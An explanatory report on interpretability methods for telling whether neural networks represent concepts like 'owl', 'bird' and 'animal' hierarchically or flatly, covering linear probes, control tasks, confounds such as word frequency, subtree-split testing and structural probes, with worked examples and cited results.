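# Hierarchical and flat concept representations in neural networks: how they are identified and tested

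## What a concept representation is, and what hierarchical and flat mean

A concept representation is the part of a neural network's internal state that stands for a concept such as "owl" or "animal". Networks compute with lists of numbers, so a concept has to appear as a pattern in those lists. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, try to find these patterns and work out how the patterns for related concepts fit together. In a hierarchical arrangement, the pattern for "owl" builds on the pattern for "bird", which builds on the pattern for "animal". In a flat arrangement, each concept has its own pattern, which does not build on the others. A network with either arrangement could answer every question about owls correctly, so researchers cannot tell from its answers alone which one it has.

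### Activations, tokens and concept vectors

A network processes its input in a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation. An activation with d entries can be treated as a point in a d-dimensional space, called activation space, or equivalently as a vector, an arrow from the origin to that point.

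A language model starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a learned vector for each token, the token's embedding, and the layers then adjust these vectors in the light of the surrounding text. To predict the next token, the model compares its final activation with a further set of learned vectors, one for every token in the vocabulary. These are the unembedding vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

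Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here x is the text so far, λ(x) is the final activation, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The larger a token's dot product with the activation, the more likely the token.

The idea that a direction in such a space can represent a concept became prominent with word embeddings. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" gave roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", as if one direction encoded gender. The pattern was less consistent than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that embeddings from GloVe, a popular method, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

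A concept vector is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept. Gender has a natural contrast between male and female, so researchers can get a vector for it by subtracting the representation of one from that of the other. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended concept vectors to concepts without a natural contrast, such as "is an animal". Any study of hierarchy needs vectors for concepts of this kind.

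The linear representation hypothesis generalises from these cases: networks encode concepts as directions. In the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give it, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept vectors:

h(x) ≈ c₁(x)v₁ + c₂(x)v₂ + … + cₙ(x)vₙ

The activation for input x is h(x), the vector for the first concept is v₁, and the weight c₁(x) is the degree to which that concept is present. For a French sentence about a dog, the weights on "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" would be high and most others zero. There is reason to expect representations of roughly this form because a layer consists mostly of linear operations, so a later layer can pick up a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction, but needs several steps otherwise.

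Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the formula, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version is false because several language models encode the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defender can say that any counterexample is simply not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should specify the model, layer, concept and data it applies to. A network trained on the board game Othello shows why the concept should be specified. Linear readouts of whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while readouts of whether a piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

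The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, where activations are multiplied by unembedding vectors, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch, and results about unembedding vectors don't automatically apply to middle layers.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the vector a researcher adds to an activation to push it towards a concept and the vector used to read the concept out are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as d numbers. Suppose someone redescribes a two-dimensional space by doubling its first coordinate. An added vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a reading vector (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same scores as before. Angles can change too. The vectors (1, 1) and (1,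 −1) are at right angles, but after the change they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. Much of the evidence for hierarchy consists of angles, so it depends on a prior choice of how to measure the space.

### Superposition

Only d vectors can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap slightly. If all concept vectors have length one, reading concept i from an activation gives

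vᵢ · h = cᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the wanted value, and the sum is interference from the other concepts present. When few concepts are present at once, the interference is usually small, and a non-linear step can remove it.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can use this solution. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

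Representing more concepts than there are dimensions creates ambiguity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red and a medium salmon then land on the same point, because the salmon's green and blue cancel part of its red. Allowing at most two colours at a time removes the ambiguity, but it also makes salmon, which mixes all three, impossible to represent.

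In high dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller. Shi and colleagues quote a standard bound showing that 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions must include at least one pair with an overlap of about 0.015 or more, where 1 means identical direction. So unrelated concepts can have similarities slightly different from zero, and a faint similarity between "owl" and "animal" is not evidence of hierarchy.

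### Kinds, parts and stages

The word "hierarchy" covers at least three relations in this literature, and a finding about one says little about the others.

The hierarchies in this report are hierarchies of kinds, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Psychologists call such a system a taxonomy. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) uses a definition in which each category except the broadest lies entirely inside one broader category without filling it. "Bird" is the child concept of "animal" and the parent concept of "owl". Whatever is true of every animal is true of every owl, so a network can benefit from building child concepts out of their parents.

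Parts and wholes also form a hierarchy. A beak is part of an owl, but it is not a kind of owl and does not inherit an owl's properties. Rosch and colleagues excluded sets such as parts of the body from their study for this reason. Language models may also represent the two relations differently. Lee and colleagues' survey lists kind relations among the linear findings and part–whole relations as "not observed", though the results come from different studies of different models.

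A network's processing stages are different from a hierarchy of concepts. Early layers of an image classifier contain neurons that respond to simple curves, and later layers combine simple features into complex ones. But "curve" does not belong in a taxonomy of animals, either as a parent of "owl" or as a kind of animal. A network could have many such stages and still end with a flat set of animal concepts, or it could hold a whole taxonomy within one layer.

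### An owl in four coordinates

In a flat representation of four concepts in a four-dimensional space, each concept has its own coordinate. In a hierarchical representation of the same concepts in that space, each child is its parent plus a refinement. For example, "bird" is "animal" plus the features that distinguish birds, and "owl" is "bird" plus the features that distinguish owls. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

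| Concept | Flat vector | Hierarchical vector | Cosine with "owl", flat | Cosine with "owl", hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.58 |
| bird | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.82 |
| fish | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.41 |
| owl | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The representation of "owl" is no more similar to that of "bird" than to that of "fish" in the flat version. In the hierarchical version, similarity follows the tree, so "bird" is closest to "owl" and "fish" is furthest away.

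The dot product of the "owl" vector with the "animal" vector is 1 in the hierarchical version and 0 in the flat one. A probe (a small model that reads a property from activations) can still learn from the flat vectors that owls are animals. If it is trained on all four, it can put a weight of 1 on every coordinate and score each vector as an animal, but it has then only learned a list of members. Adding a heron requires a fifth coordinate for the heron's own peculiarities. The flat heron is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the probe gives it 0 because no training example used the fifth coordinate. The hierarchical heron is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), so a probe that reads the first coordinate classifies it correctly without retraining. A probe's success is therefore evidence for a hierarchy only when it extends to animals that were not in the training data.

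The example is tidier than a real network. Each refinement uses a new coordinate, so it is perpendicular to its parent, but "parent plus refinement" does not require that. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that the hierarchical geometry of language models is robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept vectors.

The other simplification is that each input switches on only one vector. Suppose a network has the four flat vectors but switches on "animal", "bird" and "owl" together whenever the input is an owl. The activation is then (1, 1, 0, 1), the same as in the hierarchical version. The dependence is now in which features fire together ("owl" never fires without "bird") rather than in the vectors. This still counts as a hierarchical representation, but a researcher who looked only at the angles between the four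 feature vectors would miss it. The same issue arises with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate learned features.

### The same question about human memory

Psychologists debated these alternatives long before language models existed. In the late 1960s, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that human memory stores concepts in a tree, with "is a" links connecting canary to bird and bird to animal. Each fact is stored at the highest point where it applies, so "breathes" is stored with "animal" and not repeated below it, which psychologists call cognitive economy. As Langston explains in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*, the model predicts that people should take longer to confirm a sentence that requires following more links, so "a canary is a bird" should take longer than "a canary is a canary".

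Only some reaction times fitted the hierarchical model's predictions. People confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "a chicken is a bird", although each pair is one link apart. They also confirm "a chicken is an animal" faster than "a chicken is a bird", which reverses the predicted order. Exceptions were also a problem, because if "has leaves" is stored with "plant", something must cancel it for pine trees.

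Rosch and colleagues found that some levels of a taxonomy add many more shared attributes than others. They asked 200 students to list the attributes of everyday objects at three levels of generality. The students agreed on 3 attributes for furniture, an average of 9 for items such as chairs and tables, and 10.3 for narrower items such as kitchen chairs. Rosch and colleagues named the middle level, which added the most attributes, the basic level. For living things, the basic level was more general than they had expected. It was "bird", which already had 11 attributes, rather than "eagle" or "sparrow". Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts categorise objects in their own field just as quickly at the narrower level as at the basic level. Since the steps in a person's taxonomy are uneven and vary in size with what the person knows, there is little reason to expect equal steps in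 a network that learned from human text.

The third proposal dropped the stored tree. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) developed a distributed account, in which knowledge is stored in the strengths of many connections and each concept is a pattern of activity over shared units. They built on a small network by David Rumelhart that learned facts about eight plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. At the start of training, all eight patterns were similar. The patterns for plants and animals separated first, then those for birds and fish and for trees and flowers, and finally those for individual species. The training facts included category names, but the order was the same without them, because animals share many properties that plants lack.

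Rumelhart then added a sparrow and trained the network only on the facts that it was a bird, an animal and a living thing. The sparrow's pattern came to resemble those of the robin and the canary, and the network correctly output that sparrows have wings and can fly. Collins and Quillian's tree would have generalised in the same way, but in the network the hierarchy was present only as similarity among patterns. The hierarchical version of the owl example is a simplified picture of this kind of hierarchy.

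### Reading and steering models

Developers already use concept vectors to monitor models and change their behaviour. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, grounds them in the linear representation hypothesis. Whether concepts form a hierarchy affects both uses. For example, someone who monitors a model for deception wants to detect kinds of deception that were not among the training examples. One vector may cover every kind if they share a parent component, but if the kinds are flat, the monitor needs a separate vector for each and will miss any kind that has none.

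Steering means adding a vector to an activation, or subtracting one, to change what the model does. In the hierarchical version, subtracting "bird" from "owl" also removes "animal", leaving (0, 0, 0, 1). Subtracting only the refinement that separates birds from other animals leaves (1, 0, 0, 1), an animal that is not a bird but keeps the features specific to owls. In the flat version, subtracting "bird" does not change the readings for "animal" or "owl". A developer therefore cannot predict the side effects of steering without knowing which arrangement the model uses.

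Even a correct concept vector would only approximate what a model does with the concept in a given sentence. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how far the activations for about 1,000 words moved when the surrounding prompt changed. Each word's activations moved in their own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation. A steering vector that works for "owl" in one context may therefore be somewhat inaccurate in another, regardless of the taxonomy's shape.

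## Choosing test concepts and training a probe for each

To test whether a network's representation of "owl" builds on its representation of "bird", researchers need concepts with known parents and a vector for each concept. They take the concepts from an existing taxonomy and usually get the vectors from probes. Either source can make a hierarchy appear where the network has none, or hide one that it has.

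### Reference hierarchies

Most studies of language models start from WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words by "is a kind of" relations. It covers most common nouns and has a separate entry for each meaning of a word, so the bird called a crane and the machine called a crane are listed separately.

WordNet is not a tree, however. It lists "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal", for example, but most tests need one parent per concept. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* chose the parents that put each concept as deep as possible below the root. It also dropped ambiguous words and words that are not single tokens in the language model Gemma, then attached each remaining word to its nearest remaining ancestor. Dropping words changes distances. WordNet has "bird of prey" between "owl" and "bird", so removing "bird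 of prey" shortens the distance between the other two from two steps to one.

Some WordNet categories are used mainly by experts. "Vertebrate" and "chordate" lie between "bird" and "animal", but few people write "chordate" outside zoology, and a network trained on general text may gain little from representing it. If researchers find no vector for "chordate", the reason may be that everyday language rarely uses this category, rather than that the network's representation is flat.

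Specialist taxonomies also have too few examples of some concepts. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) studied how a network for tabular data represents the diagnoses of emergency patients in *ConceptTracer*. They used standard medical codes at three levels, such as "signs and symptoms", "shock" and "cardiogenic shock". Many of the narrower codes appeared in very few records, so the researchers excluded every code with fewer than 100 cases. A child concept can never have more examples than its parent, and a probe may score worse on the child only because it has fewer examples.

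Named things provide more test concepts. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) built trees of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The place tree has almost 28,000 entries at its lowest level, while the organism tree has 461. Babe Ruth falls under "baseball player", and Tokyo falls under Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. The place tree tests a different relation from the one between owls and birds, because Tokyo is part of Japan, whereas an owl is a kind of bird.

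For image classifiers, test concepts usually come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose categories are taken from WordNet's hierarchy. No class in ImageNet's standard set of 1,000 is the parent of another, so researchers have to build broader concepts such as "bird" or "animal" by pooling photographs from narrower classes. More than 100 of the classes are dog breeds, so the hierarchy is far more detailed for dogs than for anything else.

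### Which vectors to read

A token's unembedding vector is the same in every context, so researchers can test the whole vocabulary without writing prompts. Park and colleagues did their WordNet study this way. But "crane" has the same vector whether it means the bird or the machine, and "Babe Ruth" has no vector of its own because it takes more than one token.

Activations in context solve both problems. In a sentence about a marsh, "crane" means the bird. For names with several tokens, Sakata and colleagues read the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole name. But that activation also carries information about the rest of the sentence, so researchers put every concept into the same template or average over many sentences.

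Probe vectors and unembedding vectors can give different results. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked both through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots. Early in the training of the largest Pythia model studied, a probe on the final activations could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence had a singular or plural subject, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance, even when the researchers substituted unembedding vectors from other intermediate snapshots.

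The choice of layer also matters. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* reports that the geometry of concept categories varies from layer to layer in Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta. Researchers usually train a separate probe at each layer, but if they then report the best test score, it may be high by chance because it was selected from dozens of scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example using BERT, an early language model from Google, with its weights replaced by random numbers. Some components of its activations still correlated "significantly" with whether film reviews were positive, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on separate validation data, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*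 (2026) does.

It helps to check that a model has learned a relation before training a probe for it. If a model has never learned that herons are birds, a failed probe is not evidence of how it arranges the concepts it has learned. Sakata and colleagues kept only the relations that each model got right in a multiple-choice test. This filter is imperfect because a model can answer correctly by chance, and the Pythia result shows that a model can also contain information that does not yet appear in its answers.

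### Fitting a concept vector

To train a probe for "animal", a researcher first collects words for animals and words for other things. The second list partly determines what the probe learns. If that list contains only tools, the probe can succeed by detecting living things, so the list should include plants as well. For a "bird" probe, the second list should include many other animals.

The researcher then runs the words through the model, records an activation h for each, and divides the words into training, validation and test sets. A linear probe computes a score from each activation:

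s(h) = w · h + b

A positive score means "animal". The researcher fits the vector w and the number b to the training set, and w then serves as the concept vector. Far more words lie outside "animal" than inside it, so a probe that always answered "no" would have high accuracy. He and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on members and non-members and is 0.5 for random guessing.

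There are three common ways to find w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for animals and 0 for everything else. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ on the validation data. Difference of means simply subtracts the average activation of the other words, μ₀, from that of the animals, μ₁:

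w = μ₁ − μ₀

Linear discriminant analysis corrects this difference for how activations vary within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly the coordinates vary together. In both methods, b usually places the boundary halfway between the two averages.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the group averages differ by (1, 0.5). Within the groups, each coordinate has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.5. Difference of means gives w = (1, 0.5), but discriminant analysis corrects for the correlation and gives w = (1, 0). The second coordinate adds no information because the groups differ on it only as much as its correlation with the first would predict. Discriminant analysis gives the same scores as whitening the activations, so that their coordinates have equal variance and no correlation,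 and then taking the difference of means.

Logistic regression suits cases where there are many labelled examples and the aim is to read the concept as accurately as possible. Difference of means suits small samples and steering, because adding w moves the average non-animal to the average animal. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses it because it makes few assumptions. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression on the two larger Llama 2 models, but not on the smallest. The weakness of difference of means is that w contains every difference between the two groups, including any in word frequency.

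Discriminant analysis is preferable when coordinates are strongly correlated and the researcher wants to compare directions. Park and colleagues used a variant of it. However, a few hundred words are too few to estimate Σ reliably in 4,096 dimensions, as the method requires. The usual solution is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a simpler matrix without correlations.

These methods are older than current language models. Three groups independently introduced linear probes for the inner layers of deep networks in 2016. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google popularised "concept activation vectors" for image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to separate, say, pictures of stripes from random pictures, and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the vector for stripes. They then measured how much a small step in that direction changed the network's score for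 "zebra".

### When the probe learns the task itself

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate 200 training words into any two groups, even groups chosen at random. High accuracy on the training words is therefore not evidence that the network represents the concept. Test accuracy can also be misleading if the test data contains the same words in new sentences.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the same 45 tags used for parts of speech, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy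 on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Selectivity also complicated the comparison of layers. Accuracy on ELMo's second layer was 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first, but selectivity was higher, at 31.4, perhaps because individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer.

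The same calculation works for "animal". Suppose a test set has 100 activations, half of them from animal words, and 80 come from words that also appear in the training set. The control task labels each word "animal" or "not animal" by coin toss. A probe that memorised every training label would get those 80 right and about half of the other 20, so the highest expected score on the control task is 90%. Suppose a linear probe scores 94% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, while a larger probe scores 95% and 88%. Their selectivities are 34 and 7 points. The larger probe's one-point advantage on the real labels is poor evidence about the network, because memorisation could account for most of that probe's score. Its accuracy on the 20 activations from words outside the training set would be more informative.

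Control tasks have limits. With unembedding vectors, each token appears only once, so no test token is in the training set and memorising tags doesn't help the probe. Control accuracy stays near chance, and selectivity adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the same study suggested the opposite.

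Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has activations and labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total length in bits is

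L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next.

A probe might be trained to label each of 1,000 words as naming an animal or not. Without the probe, each label takes one bit to encode. If the probe needs 100 examples before it gives every later label a probability of 0.9, each of the remaining 900 labels takes 0.15 bits, and the total is about 237 bits. If the probe is useless until it has seen 500 examples, the total is about 576 bits, even though its final accuracy is the same.

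In ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the tags, was 302,000 for the random tags and only 173,000 for the real ones. Of ten versions of the probe, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten had a shorter description length for the real ones. Description length also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. Replacing the weights above ELMo's lowest layer with random ones reduced accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but increased description length from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

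### Frequency and wording

A probe can also succeed by detecting a property that is only correlated with the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. The risk is serious for taxonomies because general words such as "animal" tend to be more common than specific ones such as "heron", so a probe for how general a concept is may be measuring little more than word frequency.

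He et al. ran the most thorough recent controls, using WordNet categories, for whether a probe's accuracy merely reflects token properties such as frequency and length. They trained a logistic probe on unembedding vectors for each of 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, median balanced accuracy rose from 0.499 before the model was trained to 0.874 at the end of its training. They compared these probes with one given only token properties, including frequency and length. They also trained probes on random sets of tokens with matching properties and on labels shuffled among similar tokens. Within the first 1% of the model's training, the probes for all 35 categories outperformed 95% of the results from each of these last two controls. Frequency and length therefore cannot explain the results, although some other property shared by the tokens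 in a category still could.

Spelling is another giveaway, as in "goldfish" and "blackbird". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing each probe with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input achieve without the network, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is how much of the gap the probe covers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

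Garg applied this test to well-known probes that read the coordinates of places from Llama 2. The probes passed for places around the world, where letter sequences in the names alone explained 61% of the variation in coordinates and the probes explained 63–77% of the rest. They failed for places within New York City, where letter sequences explained 33% of the variation and the probe on the smallest model explained 22%.

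Concepts with misleading names make a harder test. A starfish is not a fish and a ladybird is not a bird, so a probe that relies on spelling will misclassify them. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran an equivalent test on probes that predict which capabilities a user's request requires. On requests with misleading wording, the accuracy of the probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94% to 60%, while that of a classifier given only the words fell from 83% to 39%. The probe was using more than the wording, but the ordinary test had greatly overstated its accuracy.

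### Splitting by subtree

Related words can also leak information from the training set to the test set. He et al. checked the simplest case by never splitting variants such as "dog" and "Dog" between the two sets. Median accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.841, so near-duplicates had raised it only slightly.

Testing for a hierarchy also requires holding out a whole subtree, for example by training on fish and mammals and testing on birds. Otherwise, if the training set contains sparrows, trout and mice, and the test set contains robins, salmon and rats, an "animal" probe could succeed by detecting birds, fish and mammals separately. The table shows what to expect from an "animal" probe under three simplified arrangements.

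| How the network represents animals | Same species, new sentences | New species of familiar classes | A whole class held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each species has its own coordinate | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Birds share a coordinate, as do fish and mammals | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| All animals share a coordinate | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Only the last column distinguishes a shared "animal" component from a list of classes. Even that column can't rule out a shared "living thing" component unless the non-animals in the test set include plants.

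Sakata and colleagues split their trees this way. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. With such a split, an ordinary classifier cannot predict "Japan" as a parent if that label never appeared in training, so they had to give their conventional classifier part of the test data. It still predicted the correct parent only 55% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Their own method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, avoids the problem by learning a general map from child to parent.

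Other recent work supports testing probes on unfamiliar material. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language proficiency tended to pick up the language and topic of the training texts. Garg's reanalysis had a more encouraging result. Probes trained on statements about numbers to detect whether a statement is true scored 97% on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 49%, which is chance. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* adds the requirement that a probe should fail on properties that merely correlate with its target. For example, an "animal" probe should recognise unfamiliar birds but should not sort plants by how common their names are.

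A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that failure shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at that point in the network. The property may be present at another layer or in a non-linear form.

### Why good scores for "animal" and "bird" do not show a hierarchy

A flat network might represent "sparrow" as (1, 0, 0, 0), "robin" as (0, 1, 0, 0), "trout" as (0, 0, 1, 0) and "oak" as (0, 0, 0, 1). With a threshold of ½, an "animal" probe with weights (1, 1, 1, 0) and a "bird" probe with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) both classify all four words correctly. The cosine between the two weight vectors is 2/√6, or about 0.82, the same as between "bird" and "owl" in the earlier hierarchical example.

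The similarity comes entirely from the labels. Every bird is also an animal, so both probes give positive weight to "sparrow" and "robin". A meaningless category of sparrow, robin and oak has weights (1, 1, 0, 1), and its cosine with "bird" is also 0.82. Researchers who compare probe vectors for parents and children therefore need to make the same comparison for arbitrary categories nested in the same way.

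Testing on new species would reveal the problem with this particular network, as the heron did in the earlier example. But two probes can both generalise even if neither concept depends on the other, as might happen with "bird" and "edible". Each probe's score shows only that its own concept can be read from the network, so two good scores don't establish a hierarchy, which is a relation between concepts.

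Some researchers have tried to probe the relation directly by giving the probe two words and training it to predict whether one is a kind of the other. But if "animal" is nearly always the parent in the training pairs, the probe can predict "yes" whenever it detects "animal", without using the other word. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that Ravichander and colleagues tested such a probe on 576 pairs from WordNet and concluded that probe scores can be inflated and that BERT does not represent the relation consistently.

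## Testing what shape a set of concepts takes: trees, lattices and curves

Separate probes cannot show how a network relates its concepts, so researchers also fit a shape, such as a tree or a circle, to the activations for many concepts. Because a flexible method can fit almost any shape to almost any activations, the fitted shape should be judged by how well it predicts the positions of concepts left out of the fit.

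### Trees and the structural probe

The standard test for trees comes from the study of grammar. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link from "was". In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the distances between a model's activations for words match the number of links between those words in the tree.

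Activations carry much besides grammar, so the structural probe first learns a matrix B that keeps and rescales some directions and discards the rest. It then estimates the number of links between words i and j as a squared distance:

d(i, j) ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training fits a single matrix B across all sentences to bring these estimates as close as possible to the true numbers. Hewitt and Manning found matrices that gave close estimates for the language models ELMo and BERT, but not for simple baselines.

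The same probe works for a taxonomy if concepts replace words and "is a kind of" steps replace grammatical links. For example, owls and herons are kinds of bird, and birds are a kind of animal. The table gives each concept's position after multiplication by B and the resulting squared distances.

| Concept | Position | To animal | To bird | To owl | To heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
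| bird | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| owl | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| heron | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Every squared distance equals the number of steps in the tree. Ordinary distances could not do this, because "bird" would have to lie exactly halfway between "animal" and "owl" and also halfway between "animal" and "heron", which would put "owl" and "heron" at the same point. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) proved that squared distances can match the step counts in any tree. Their construction starts with the root at the origin and places each child one unit from its parent, in a new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so a tree of n concepts needs n − 1 dimensions. This is the "parent plus refinement" arrangement of the earlier owl example, and it suggests testing for right angles directly. Real trees are less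 regular. In BERT, Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of a link varied from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

Distances alone do not show which concept is the parent. In the table, "animal", "owl" and "heron" are each one step from "bird" and two steps from one another, so any of them could be the parent of "bird". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes the same problem for grammar, where the structural probe captures neither the direction nor the type of a link. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay that accompanied the original study, describes a second probe that addresses direction by learning a matrix B that makes the squared length ‖Bh‖² equal to a word's depth in the tree. In the example, "animal" has depth 0, "bird" has depth 1, and "owl" and "heron" have depth 2, so "animal"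 is the root.

A more serious problem is that the probe can create the tree. Suppose the network stores the same four concepts as flat vectors, from (1, 0, 0, 0) for "animal" to (0, 0, 0, 1) for "heron". They are all equally far apart, but a matrix can send four independent vectors anywhere, including to the positions in the table. The probe then fits the tree perfectly even though the network's vectors don't form one.

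Testing the probe on a concept held out of its training helps distinguish a hierarchical network from a flat one. "Barn owl" should be one step from "owl", two from "bird" and three from "animal" and "heron". In the flat network, "barn owl" has its own coordinate, which B maps to zero because no training example used it. The probe therefore places "barn owl" at the origin, the same point as "animal". In a hierarchical network, "barn owl" is "owl" plus a refinement, and the probe places it at the same point as "owl". Each distance is then one step too short, but the order is right. Using a large set of concepts also helps, because a matrix cannot map vectors to arbitrary positions when there are more vectors than dimensions.

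### WordNet distances in language models

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the structural probe to 35,352 nouns from WordNet. They counted the links between each pair of nouns and trained a probe with 200 output dimensions to reproduce the counts. They left out verbs and adjectives because a probe could score well just by separating parts of speech. They held out about a fifth of the nouns in each category for testing and measured the correlation between the predicted and true counts.

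| Model | Training data | Correlation with WordNet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | text | 0.42 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | English text | 0.29 |
| Pythia, 70 million | English text | 0.12 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 315 million | English speech | 0.15 |
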